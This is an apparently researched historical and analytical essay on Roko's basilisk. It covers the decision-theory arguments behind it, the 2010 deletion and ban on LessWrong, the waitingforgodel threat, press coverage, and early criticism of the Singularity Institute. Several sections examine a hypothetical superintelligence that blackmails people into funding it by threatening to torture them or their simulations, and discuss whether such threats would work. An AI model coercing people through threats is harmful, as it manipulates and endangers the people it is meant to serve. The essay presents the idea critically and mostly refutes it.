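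Many retellings reverse this. The RationalWiki article opens by comparing the argument to Pascal's wager and describing it as suggesting that people should accept certain ideas about the singularity or support them with money. It later reports that Roko wanted to change the AI's goals. An anonymous chain message that circulates on Discord and other platforms, *what is rokos basilisk*, goes much further, telling readers that they can no longer plead ignorance, suggesting that they donate to AI research, and asking them to post the text on all their accounts.

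Roko claimed that *if* people built a certain kind of AI, it would punish those who had not helped. A reader who thinks the AI is coming whatever he does may conclude that he had better help, but if he thinks people can still choose a different design, he may conclude that they should. Roko drew the second conclusion, but he also advised frightened donors on how to escape punishment, and someone who saw only that advice could easily mistake the post for a demand. They could then see a user's criticism of the institute's plans as an attempt by the institute or its supporters to frighten people into giving money. Neither account of the affair cites anyone at the institute who used the argument to raise funds.

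Commenters attacked the argument as soon as it appeared. According to the Alignment Forum entry, they mostly objected that an AI that already existed would have no reason to waste resources punishing people for past decisions. *Roko's basilisk* reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in greater danger, which suggests that a few took it seriously. But the same article says that the deleted comments contained extensive refutations, and this claim carries some weight because the article was not written to flatter LessWrong.

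### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

The commenters objected that the AI would gain nothing from the punishment, because punishment in the future cannot cause a donation in the past. This did not settle the matter for many of Roko's readers, who accepted a theory of decision-making on which an agent should sometimes do things that bring it no benefit afterwards.

The usual introduction to the theory is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices almost perfectly, offers a player two boxes. One is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars, and the other is opaque. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. If Omega predicted that he would take only the opaque box, it has put a million dollars inside. If it predicted that he would take both, it has left the opaque box empty. Omega can no longer change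 what is in the boxes when the player chooses.

Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, tells an agent to choose the action that will cause the best results. It recommends taking both boxes, because the million is either there or not, and either way the second box adds 1,000 dollars. But players who reason like this get 1,000 dollars, while those who take one box get a million. On LessWrong, taking one box was the standard answer. *Cheating Omega*, a forum post that tries to beat Omega with a quantum coin flip, calls that answer controversial but assumes readers have already heard that it is the rational one.

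Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was meant to explain why. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Omega made its prediction by modelling how the player thinks. If the player's reasoning leads him to take one box, the same reasoning in Omega's model led to the same answer, and Omega filled the box. The choice therefore matches the prediction without affecting the past.

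The theory also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 10 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 15 dollars and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so a causal decision theorist defects. But if the other player is an exact copy who will reason identically, the only possible results are 10 dollars each or 1 dollar each, and it seems foolish to choose the 1 dollar. Two agents who know that they both follow timeless decision theory can cooperate even if they never communicate and live centuries apart.

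In 2010 the theory was unfinished. Yudkowsky's paper runs to about 120 pages but postpones the formal statement of the algorithm. Nobody had fully formalised Wei Dai's related proposal, updateless decision theory, either. In that theory, an agent chooses the best overall policy for responding to whatever it might observe, instead of choosing the best action once it has observed something.

### How a threat might work without communication

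If two agents can cooperate across centuries by predicting each other, perhaps one can also threaten the other. Members of the forum had begun to discuss this some months before Roko's post. In March 2010, Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* described a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a decision theory workshop held by the institute. In the model, a countess has had an affair with a baron. A blackmailer who credibly commits to revealing the affair unless she pays will generally get his money, and so will not have to reveal anything. This is true even if the blackmailer is the baron, who would suffer as much from the scandal as she would, because he takes no risk so long as he is sure that she will pay.

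The people closest to the theory did not yet know what it implied about threats. A reader asked what would stop the countess from committing first never to respond to blackmail. Someone pointed out that the workshop had found only a countess designed in a particular way to be vulnerable, and that the baron wins if he predicts her better than she predicts him. Another attendee enjoyed the workshop but left more confused than before.

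The Alignment Forum entry explains Roko's version with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, but she knows his source code exactly and is certain that he will exist one day. Bob's program will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Because Alice knows this, she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob doesn't exist yet.

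If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would not bother to punish Alice, because she would have made her decision by the time he could act. She could see this from his code, so the threat would be empty. If he followed timeless decision theory, he could take into account that Alice had in effect run his program in her head. His policy and her choice would then be connected, much as the choices of two copies of the same agent are in the prisoner's dilemma. This is why the objection that punishment cannot change the past did not satisfy everyone. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that most arguments for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma also cast doubt on that objection.

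### A worked example

The table uses invented payoffs to show what must be true for the threat to work. Helping the AI lowers a person's payoff by 10, and being punished lowers it by 1,000. Punishing him lowers the AI's payoff by 1, and his past help raises it by 100. Each cell lists the person's payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI punishes people who did not help | AI never punishes |
|---|---|---|
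| Person helps | −10, +100 | −10, +100 |
| Person does not help | −1,000, −1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs illustrate the commenters' objection. Once the AI exists, the person has either helped or not. If he helped, there is nothing to punish. If he did not, punishing him leaves the AI with −1 instead of 0 and cannot recover the 100 it would have gained from his help.

A policy of punishment helps the AI only if the person's choice depends on it. If he would help an AI that punishes and ignore one that doesn't, the policy raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 100. If he refuses regardless of threats, the AI gets −1 with the policy and 0 without it, so an AI that can predict him has no reason to threaten him. Yudkowsky gave this answer in his first reply to Roko, calling it an obvious equilibrium to accept every mutually beneficial bargain of this kind and ignore every attempt at blackmail. He added that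 nobody had yet proved it formally.

Someone who might give in to the threat has to consider how likely punishment is. If he thinks the probability is *p*, he loses 1,000*p* on average by refusing and 10 by helping, so he gives in when he thinks *p* is above 1 per cent. A larger punishment lowers this threshold. If he stood to lose 1,000,000, he would give in at anything above 1 in 100,000. Telling a frightened person that the scenario is improbable is therefore not enough, because the threatened punishment can always be made large enough to outweigh a small probability. It is better to point out that *p* depends on his own willingness to give in, because an accurate predictor has a reason to threaten him only if the threat could work.

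Refusing protects a person less well if the AI cannot tell people apart. Suppose it must apply one policy to a large group, and a fraction *q* of them would give in. If it punishes everyone who refuses, it gains 100 from each person who gives in and loses 1 for each person it punishes. Its average gain per person is 100*q* − (1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. A few timid people could therefore make the policy worthwhile, and those who refused would suffer for it. But this assumes that the timid people are responding to the AI's real policy. If they would be just as frightened of an AI that never punished anyone, it could gain the same 100 from each of them and avoid the loss from punishing.

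### What a person would have to know about the AI

That last point is the basis of Yudkowsky's main objection in 2014. A blackmailing AI would much prefer people to *believe* that it would punish them, without having to do so. For the threat to be real, a person must be able to tell an AI that will carry it out from one that is bluffing, which would require very detailed knowledge of the AI. Two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma might find a way to gain such knowledge of each other if both badly want to cooperate, but a human has no motive to make a similar effort to become a blackmailer's victim. As far as Yudkowsky could tell, nobody, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail even on purpose.

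In Newcomb's problem only Omega has to be a good predictor, and Omega is one by definition. Roko's argument also requires the human to predict the superintelligence. Alice could do this because she had Bob's source code. Roko's readers had only a few paragraphs about an AI that nobody knew how to build. They could imagine an AI that punishes people as easily as one that doesn't, and they learned nothing from imagining either about the program that someone might eventually write. The novelist Charles Stross added that if that program came about through a long series of self-improvements, people alive today would have only a remote part in its creation. He compared punishing them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendants.

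The AI would also need detailed knowledge of the human, and the RationalWiki article argues that most of the information needed to reconstruct a dead person's mind would no longer exist. It also points out that the threat to punish a simulation can only influence someone who regards the simulation's suffering as his own. Yudkowsky held that an accurate copy of a person *is* that person, and many of the people the argument upset seem to have shared this view. But the objection about simulations would not reassure a donor who might still be alive when the AI arrived.

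### Rival AIs and a good AI's motives

Yudkowsky also remarked in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite demands. This is the standard reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that living as a Christian is worthwhile because the possible reward is infinite, and critics answered that some other god might punish people for doing so. Roko himself applied this "many gods" objection to his argument in 2020. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments and finds it significant that the idea came from a community that openly looked down on religion.

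In the example, suppose a rival AI would inflict the same penalty of 1,000 on people who *did* help, and the person thinks the probability of this is *r*. Helping is now worthwhile only if *p* is more than one percentage point greater than *r*. Someone who knows nothing about either AI has no reason to think it is. The objection is weaker against someone who believes, for instance, that programmers are more likely to aim for CEV than for its opposite. If the penalty were large enough, giving in would be worthwhile even if *p* were only slightly greater than *r*.

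The next objection is that a CEV-based AI, the kind in Roko's first premise, is supposed to do what people would want if they were wiser, and very few people want to see others tortured for having kept part of their income. Roko would presumably reply that people also want to save 150,000 lives a day, and that a sufficiently cold calculation favours the threat. But that calculation relies on a crude form of utilitarianism that CEV does not prescribe. Yudkowsky later put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it at about zero, and said that if he had ever expected a design to behave like that, he would have built a different AI.

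Roko's agreement with the mob also undermines his fifth premise, that people would give more if they expected punishment. If people respond to the threat of torture by stopping an AI's builders instead of funding them, the policy delays the AI that adopts it. In the example, the AI would then suffer a loss instead of receiving help worth 100, so it would do better with a reputation for kindness.

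### What remained uncertain

These objections are strong enough to reject the argument Roko posted, but they do not prove that every variant fails. In his 2014 statement, which the Alignment Forum entry reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way around the obstacles he had described, but that someone else might. He said there were further obstacles, which he kept to himself in case his reasoning had a flaw, so readers cannot assess them. Anyone who thinks the argument can be repaired still has the burden of proof, and would have to explain how a human could know an unbuilt AI's policy well enough for that policy to depend on the human's response.

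The general theory also had a gap, because nobody had shown formally that an agent using timeless or updateless decision theory gives in to blackmail, or that it never does. Part of the difficulty is defining blackmail. The advice to accept good bargains and ignore threats is only useful if one can tell them apart, and a seller who will walk away unless the buyer pays 5 dollars more is also using an unwelcome outcome to influence someone. The LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* tries to define a threat by comparing it with a default, which is roughly what the other party would have done if he were not trying to exert influence. Its writer suggested that the default might be whatever uses fewer resources to exert influence, but admitted that he could not see clearly how to make this precise.

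Yudkowsky later described a response that doesn't depend on the definition. Two people must divide 10 dollars, and one demands 6, threatening to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky considers 5 fair, so in the other person's place he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding 6 then gets just under 5 dollars on average, less than by asking for a fair share. The drawback is that both sometimes get nothing. The method also requires some idea of what is fair, and people may disagree about that too.

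Not all decision theorists accept that refusing threats is rational. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, later proposed functional decision theory as a successor to the timeless version, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote a critical review of their paper that opens with a blackmail case. Donald has a secret, and Stormy considers threatening to reveal it unless he pays her. If he refuses and exposes her, she is disgraced as a blackmailer, but his secret comes out as well. Schwarz explains that, on the standard view, this is one of the situations in which a person would be better off being irrational. If Donald were known to refuse at any cost, he might never receive the threat, but once he has received it, paying may be the better choice. Yudkowsky and his colleagues think a theory of rationality should recommend being the kind of person who refuses. Their critics reply that having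 that reputation is good but doesn't make refusing rational once the threat has arrived.

More recent work focuses on cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld argues that in a large enough universe, an agent that considers the values of similar agents elsewhere makes it more likely that they will consider its values, even if they can never meet. *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, by Conitzer and Oesterheld, proposes a research programme on the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, which differ from the agents that game theorists usually study. Two programs that can read each other's code might have the mutual knowledge that Roko's donors lacked, so the best objection to his argument might not apply to threats between AIs.

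## The deletion of the post and the five-year ban, 2010–2015

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the post, partly in capital letters. He quoted Roko's remark that one person at the Singularity Institute had worried about the idea so much that they had terrible nightmares, and soon told Roko to "listen to me very closely, you idiot". In the comment, which the Alignment Forum's entry *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, Yudkowsky argued that a distant superintelligence has a motive to carry out its blackmail only if people think about it in enough detail, so they should not. He said he was banning the post to spare readers nightmares and to avoid giving such an AI that motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try it knew the necessary detail, and was not sure that he did.

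He ended by explaining why he was shouting about what sounded like a crazy idea. He wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do extremely evil things, and that people should be extremely cautious about doing that. He then deleted the post with all its comments and banned the subject from the site. He did not ban Roko, who deleted his own account soon afterwards.

Yudkowsky's warning was a poor way to calm readers. A frightened reader can usually deal with a bad argument by working through it until he finds the mistake, but Yudkowsky had told his readers that thinking this one through in detail was the dangerous part.

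### The July open thread

The dispute moved to that month's open thread, a page where users could raise any subject. One user wrote that he would be very angry in Roko's place and was angry already. Another replied that, given the scale of what was at stake, a post that raised the chance of a disastrous AI by even a trillionth of a per cent was almost certainly not worth publishing.

Another user called this silly. He said nobody could put a probability on the effect of a blog post, or even be confident whether it raised or lowered the risk. He argued that deleting posts made the forum look like "a bunch of paranoid nutjobs", which would make it harder for members to achieve their aims and so increase the danger they wanted to reduce. He also warned that people could use the argument to justify almost anything. The angry user gave examples ranging from a deleted comment to mass murder. If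 members really acted on tiny probabilities, he asked, why wouldn't they bomb Google once they thought it was about to release a dangerous AI?

The ban also had defenders. One, who had read the post, thought it posed a very unlikely but extremely bad danger and a milder one, for which the post contained evidence (presumably the nightmares). He added that Roko seemed to have come to think that spreading the idea was dangerous. Another argued that people who had read the post probably agreed with the deletion, because nobody had reposted it, whereas users of the news site Digg had reposted a leaked encryption key everywhere after the site removed it in 2007. Roko's readers may only have been polite, though, and the angry user said he had kept a backup of the entire site, including deleted comments. One user took Yudkowsky's word that the post was dangerous, because Yudkowsky knew far more about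 AI than he did. Another, who had not seen the post, asked whether deleting it solved anything when someone could publish it elsewhere.

The objection identified a real weakness, although nobody in the thread had proposed bombing anyone. When the whole human future is at stake, even a tiny probability outweighs every ordinary consideration, so anyone who can choose the probability can get whatever answer they like. Before the end of the year, another user tried this on Yudkowsky.

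### The waitingforgodel threat

In December 2010, a discussion called *Best career models for doing research?* turned to the ban. One user discovered that his comment mentioning Roko's post was gone. He had asked in the comment for a warning if he went too far, so that he could edit it, but nobody warned him. Others called this creepy. Someone pointed out that moderators commonly hide trolls' comments without telling them, but thought it rude to treat people who wrote in good faith that way.

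About seven weeks earlier, a user called waitingforgodel had vowed to increase existential risk by 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, whenever a moderator censored a post or comment. On 10 December, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (waitingforgodel, 2010), he announced that Yudkowsky had deleted something earlier that day and that he had carried out his threat 20 minutes later. His method was to send emails, and perhaps make some telephone calls, to draw conservatives' attention to a law they would find easy to support. He did not name the law, but believed it would severely reduce the chance that the first advanced AI would be Friendly. He also had software to detect deletions and was building a website to republish what it found. His own word is the only evidence that he contacted anyone.

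Commenters multiplied one in a million by the world's population and told waitingforgodel that he had just killed about 6,790 people, on average, over a blog comment. Others noted that this left out everyone who might live in the future. But the one-in-a-million figure was doubtful. One commenter put the effect of a few emails to a blogger at 10⁻¹⁵ or less, a billionth of what waitingforgodel claimed. Another doubted that a law had much chance of passing when its only advocate had publicly said it was harmful. When asked about the number, waitingforgodel explained in *All of waitingforgodel's Comments + Replies* that Yudkowsky had claimed his censorship reduced risk by about this much, and that the threat was meant to balance it. When people asked for a source, he checked his copies and admitted that he had been remembering another commenter and that Yudkowsky had never given a figure.

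He denied that he was blackmailing anyone. He argued that a country that fines drivers 100 dollars for not wearing a seat belt also uses a threat to change their behaviour, as does a moderator who promises to ban people who repeatedly post dangerous ideas. Blackmail, he said, is a single event, while a law is a standing rule about the consequences of an action. In his view, he and Yudkowsky had each made such a rule for the other.

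One commenter answered that a seat-belt fine is roughly in proportion to the offence and falls on the offender, whereas this threat was aimed at everyone on Earth because of a dispute about a forum. People also generally accept that legislators and moderators have authority over certain matters, and they can vote the legislators out or leave the forum, but nobody could vote out waitingforgodel. He replied that he had every legal right to tell Christians and Republicans about a law they might like. That was true, and nobody could have complained much if he had only been campaigning for a law. People objected because he wanted the law to do harm and meant to use that harm to control someone else.

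The affair tested the advice Yudkowsky had given in July, to ignore all attempts at blackmail. In one respect it was a harder case than Roko's, because Yudkowsky, unlike someone imagining an unbuilt AI, knew exactly what waitingforgodel was threatening and had some reason to believe him. He also cared about existential risk more than almost anything else, so if he accepted the stated figure and considered only the next deletion, he should have left the comment alone. But refusing makes sense as a policy, because giving in would have shown any user with a grievance how to get his way. One commenter wrote that the Singularity Institute "does not negotiate with terrorists", and another reasoned that the forum had to ignore this silly person to be safe from others in future.

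Waitingforgodel's policy of making threats also failed by his own standard. He said that by his calculation it reduced existential risk overall, presumably because he thought censorship did more damage than his emails. That could be true only if the threat prevented deletions. Once it was clear that Yudkowsky would not change his behaviour, every punishment added to the risk without preventing any. But the episode is weak evidence about how people should respond to a serious threat, because Yudkowsky lost almost nothing by ignoring one that was probably empty.

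Other replies on the forum were heated. One user wrote that the post had raised to 0.01 per cent his estimate of the probability that murder is the best answer to some irrational commitments. waitingforgodel called this "a bit cultish", which was partly fair, since he had only talked about using his legal rights. Yudkowsky invited anyone who still sided with waitingforgodel to find a site more suited to their intellects. He left the protest online but moved it to a less prominent section, where readers voted it down to minus 75. Several people who disliked the ban said that waitingforgodel had wasted a good case. One suggested that he should have proposed a compromise, such as putting upsetting posts into a simple cipher so that nobody would read them by accident.

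By then Roko no longer sided with the protesters. He wrote that his post should not appear in public, and that what others called censorship was an author exercising his right to retract his work. The user waitingforgodel replied that the comment deleted that day belonged to someone else, who had not known it was gone.

The deletions also made people suspect censorship where there had been none. Roko had removed one of his own comments, which said that a senior member of the institute had once criticised him for not being prepared, at least in theory, to endure torture for the cause. A user objected that he should not have been asked to remove it, then withdrew part of the objection when Roko said that nobody had asked him. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, explained that people there liked philosophical thought experiments, that he had never heard anyone promise to make severe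 sacrifices, and that he had criticised Roko for exaggerating his own devotion. Even waitingforgodel said that this sounded very sane. Shulman's public explanation made the story much less embarrassing, but nobody was free to explain the basilisk in public.

### RationalWiki, *Slate* and xkcd

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. It described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." Most commenters had rejected Roko's argument, but Yudkowsky had deleted their comments along with the post, and members could not correct the claim on their own site. The passage grew into a separate article, *Roko's basilisk*, which remained the main source on the affair for several years. According to that article, people at first referred to "the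 Forbidden Post", and the later name began to trend in Google searches only in late 2012, more than two years after the ban.

In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the idea for *Slate* under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He described the readers of LessWrong as "freaked out" and quoted a friend who called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism". But he also told readers that they had nothing to fear unless they accepted several unusual premises, and said Yudkowsky censored the subject because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he believed the basilisk would ever exist. This is close to Yudkowsky's own explanation. Auerbach wrote that some members believed all the premises, but he did not show how many. Gwern Branwen, who knew the forum well, reported that only a few people seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

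That November the popular webcomic xkcd published a strip about an AI in a box, with hover text that mentioned the basilisk. Users discussing it in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* expected thousands of people to look the word up and find RationalWiki first. Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long comment criticising RationalWiki, which the strip had not mentioned. The moderators removed the comment for being antagonistic and later restored an edited version. One LessWrong user thought Yudkowsky's outrage did him more harm than the joke, and drafted a short, amused apology for him to use instead. Another suggested that MIRI sell plush basilisks to raise money.

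Some months earlier, Yudkowsky had also banned some members of a LessWrong Facebook group without warning or explanation. Several of them had taken part in threads about the *Slate* article. In the xkcd discussion, he explained that he had discovered the group shortly before the bans and had removed everyone who made stupid comments. He said that people mocking the basilisk were one of several targets, though a perfectly legitimate one. One banned member, who had spent months wondering what he had done wrong, asked what his stupid comment had been. Yudkowsky may have been telling the whole truth, but after 2010 he could hardly expect people to believe that the basilisk was incidental to the bans.

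### How many readers came to harm

The claim that the post harmed readers began with Roko's remark about one person at the institute, who wished to remain anonymous, and it grew as people repeated it.

| Who made the claim | What they claimed |
|---|---|
| Roko, July 2010 | One person at the institute was severely worried and had terrible nightmares |
| Yudkowsky, December 2010 | He knew of at least two reports of severe distress, in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or strong tendencies towards it |
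| *New York Observer* | According to rumour, a reader had a nervous breakdown |
| *Slate*, July 2014 | Yudkowsky said that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown |
| Wikipedia, by 2021 | Yudkowsky had stated that some readers had nervous breakdowns |

A former Wikipedia administrator who checked the last of these found that none of the three sources cited for it supported it. He thought the claim came from the *Observer*'s rumour and, before that, from Roko's remark. *Slate*'s sentence was probably an intermediate step, since it already attributes the story to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had quoted Roko's remark at the top of his angry comment, and later readers sometimes mistook the words for his own. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reproduces a later critic's essay that repeats *Slate*'s version to illustrate the powers that rationalists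 ascribe to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's December statement is more specific, but he named no one, and nobody else could check it. He also said that when he deleted the post, he had not realised it could do immediate damage to unusually vulnerable readers. This is hard to reconcile with his original comment, in which he gave nightmares as a reason for the ban. Perhaps he had not yet understood how severe the distress could be.

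The best evidence comes from readers who described their own reactions in comments under *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. Several had found the idea merely silly. Others wished they did not know it, including one who said it was the only thing she felt that way about. One reader said he had not taken the post seriously when it appeared, but suffered severe mental trauma later, when he saw that other people took it seriously enough to censor it. He still did not think the argument worked, and he attributed much of his distress to existing anxiety and depression, which he blamed mainly on isolation.

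These accounts support the claim that the idea distressed a small number of people, some of them badly. They can't establish how many, because the people who suffered most may have kept quiet, while people who were unaffected may have enjoyed saying so. They also complicate the case for the ban, because the ban itself contributed to the harm for at least one reader. But a few people who had never read the post were glad that Yudkowsky had removed it, and resented waitingforgodel for making them more likely to come across it.

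### Yudkowsky's account of his mistake

In a long explanation on Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. He was shocked that Roko believed he had found an idea that would lead future AIs to torture anyone who thought of it, and had promptly published it on the internet. In Yudkowsky's view, Roko had behaved badly by Roko's own standards, whether or not the idea was true.

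Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko's version, with an AI following coherent extrapolated volition, might be correct. He had immediately generalised it to a large class of similar ideas, and he feared that some unknown member of that class might work. He thought none of them could benefit readers, so he saw no reason to leave the post up. He said his error was to shout without making clear that he did not believe the argument, because he forgot that most of his readers were not specialists.

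The user V_V disputed this account, pointing out that in 2010 Yudkowsky had told people in capital letters not to think about blackmailers in detail. V_V concluded that Yudkowsky had been genuinely scared and had thought that someone could develop Roko's argument into a correct one. Yudkowsky's later account is calmer than his original comment and was written with four years' hindsight, but the two do not contradict each other. He admits that he feared a repaired version of the argument, and even in the angry original comment he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger.

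It is less clear how far Yudkowsky regretted the deletion itself. In December 2010 Shulman said that Yudkowsky recognised it as a mistake because it had led more people to read the post. Another user understood him to mean only that it would have been better to persuade Roko privately to take the post down. On Reddit, Yudkowsky still maintained that experts on a hazardous idea should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular version fails, in case someone finds a way to repair it. He made an exception for the basilisk with some reluctance. Under this rule, someone already frightened by such an idea could never learn from experts that it was wrong.

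### The case for the ban and the case against it

In October 2015, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that the ban was no longer in effect, although moderators might still delete poor-quality discussions. His post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015), also introduced a new wiki page on the affair. The ban had already weakened in practice. The xkcd thread of the previous year ran to more than 200 comments, and a user there had asked for such a page so that people could find out what forum members actually thought.

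The first argument for the ban is that knowing about the idea does not benefit readers. If the idea is harmless, a person who never hears of it loses very little, and if some version of it works, he escapes something terrible. One commenter in 2010 was certain that the idea could not hurt him but still thought people should discourage discussion of it, because it might do great harm and could not do a comparable amount of good. Shulman, whose research at the Future of Humanity Institute Roko had garbled in the post, also thought the information had negative expected value for the overwhelming majority of readers, though he called this estimate unstable. The ban also seemed to restrict free discussion only slightly. Shulman spent half an hour trying to think of another topic with the same features and failed. He offered to bet 500 dollars against 50 that the site would not ban another topic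 within 20 months, excluding things like spam, threats and illegal activity. Someone later wrote that he regretted not taking the bet.

The claim that there was no benefit is the weakest part of this. Roko had described what he thought was a catastrophic fault in a proposed AI design, and V_V argued that a forum devoted to AI and decision theory was exactly the place to discuss it. If the fault was real, everyone who might build such a machine needed to know about it, and no private channel reached them all. Bensinger replied that if the danger was real, people should have discussed it privately first, and if it was not, the argument was bad and didn't matter much. But nobody could know in advance which was true, and a bad argument matters a good deal to someone who is losing sleep over it and would normally learn that it was wrong from a public refutation.

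Two commenters in 2015 argued about the same point by analogy with software. One said that a good engineer adds safeguards even when he sees nothing wrong with his code, and mentioned that German nuclear power stations train office workers not to cut themselves on paper. The other answered that programmers find faults by showing their code to as many people as possible. The first replied that discussing a hazardous idea in public is more like running untested code on a critical system than reviewing it. His reply is a good one if merely understanding the idea does the damage, but that would require a repaired version of the idea that worked, and nobody had produced one.

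One commenter accepted that Yudkowsky might be right in this instance but was uneasy about the precedent of forbidding people to think about something because it is dangerous to think about. The commenter argued that truly toxic ideas are very rare, so anyone who makes a habit of this will nearly always be suppressing something harmless. Others wanted to know the rules, because without a list of what moderators would delete, a user who found gaps in a discussion could not tell whether to object.

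The most familiar argument against the ban is that it made the basilisk famous, and almost everyone involved, including Yudkowsky, came to agree. Bensinger said the strategy made no sense whether or not someone might repair Roko's argument. If someone might, Yudkowsky should not have scolded Roko about it in public, and if nobody could, there was no point in continuing the ban.

A user called Houshalter thought people were drawing too general a lesson from the basilisk. "If censorship works, you will never hear about it", he wrote, so the basilisk might be the one failure in a hundred. On Reddit, whose software LessWrong had adapted, moderators constantly remove comments without the people who wrote them noticing. Reddit's technology section had a program that deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone found out. Another commenter mentioned a man who had posted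 for three years without realising that nobody could see what he wrote. Sceptics asked for proof that these cases were typical, but nobody could provide any.

LessWrong provides a little evidence for his view. In July 2010 Yudkowsky removed a well-known user's post that people were already discussing, and announced the removal in capital letters. That December, comments were deleted without announcement, and at least two commenters didn't know theirs were gone. This worked until someone, prompted by the events of July, wrote a program to look for missing comments.

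## Outside criticism and the reorganisation of the Singularity Institute, 2010–2016

In August 2010, while LessWrong's users were still arguing about Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post, one of them posted a broader criticism of him, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010). The user was a graduate student in pure mathematics who used the name multifoliaterose. He argued that Yudkowsky's public claims about his own importance were driving people away from the cause and so making human extinction more likely.

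### A critic on the forum

Multifoliaterose argued that when a speaker says something listeners find absurd, they think less of everything he supports, especially if he seems to be claiming status he hasn't earned. His main example was Yudkowsky's account of what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and the researcher Marcello Herreshoff would have the task of recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up.

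Such claims might be true, multifoliaterose wrote, but strangers could not check them. Most of the clever people he knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and he believed they took existential risk less seriously as a result. He thought donations to the institute probably did harm on balance, and advised donors to withhold their money until it required its staff to be more careful. His evidence came from a number of acquaintances from graduate school. Carl Shulman thought the institute had done the cause more good than harm, but neither had measured the institute's effect.

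Multifoliaterose had already discussed the problem with Vassar. He understood Vassar to say that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much use, but he acknowledged that he might have misunderstood and asked Vassar to state his view publicly. One commenter thought the reported view reasonable. Another pointed out that wealthy people are often not very rational, and that an extra hundred million dollars would reduce the risk even if much of it was spent badly.

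Other readers defended Yudkowsky's candour. They argued that because he was asking for donations, somebody was bound to ask whether his institute's work was worth more than everyone else's, and it was hard to see what else he could say. According to one commenter, Doug Engelbart's laboratory at SRI International closed because he spent too much time mentoring young researchers and too little on public relations. Many of those researchers went to Xerox PARC and developed his ideas about personal computing there, which suggests that an organisation can do a great deal of good even if it fails.

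Some commenters thought the post understated the problem. A newcomer cited the treatment of Roko as the worst example, and said an outsider who read about it would reasonably suspect a cult. Others worked through published checklists for identifying cults and disagreed about the result. One defender offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's salary was far above that of researchers at similar non-profits. Someone found the institute's 2008 tax return, which listed his pay as $88,610, and compared it with a median income of $69,000 where he lived. This did not settle the bet, because it didn't show what researchers at similar non-profits earned.

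In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, multifoliaterose invited the institute's staff to respond and argued that the world is too complicated for anyone to have good reason to think himself its most important person. A commenter objected that nobody could call someone with that belief overconfident without first examining the unlikely claim that would justify it. This is correct, but an outsider who lacks the expertise to examine the claim still cannot tell whether the person is overconfident.

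By October, multifoliaterose considered his series of posts a failure. He admitted in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that he should have paid more attention to public relations himself, and that his mistakes had damaged his credibility with people he hoped to influence. In 2014 he added a note to the first post saying that he had based it on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less important than he had believed, and no longer applicable to MIRI.

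### GiveWell's first questions

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show results. Some of its followers wanted to know whether to donate to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky's first short answer, from June 2010, appears in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and regretted that so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

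In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's programme for visiting fellows, and others there. According to his published notes (Karnofsky, 2011), the institute spent about 500,000 dollars a year and had raised between 500,000 and 700,000 dollars over the previous year. Peter Thiel had given 250,000 dollars of this, between about a third and a half of the total. The institute had no immediate plans for spending more money, although a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

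Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views but lacked a reason to think they were the right people for the job. He wanted patents, influential publications or commercial products, partly because working towards these would force the institute to test itself against something other than its own intuitions. The staff agreed about publications but were less sure about the rest. They wanted Friendly AI to arrive before any other kind, so releasing knowledge that was generally useful for building AGI might work against their mission.

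This was an early appeal to capability hazard, seven years before MIRI adopted a general policy of withholding results. Karnofsky suggested that the institute publish in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. These areas turned out to be less separate from AGI than he supposed, since researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation. But nothing in the interview suggests that the institute was holding back a discovery like the transformer.

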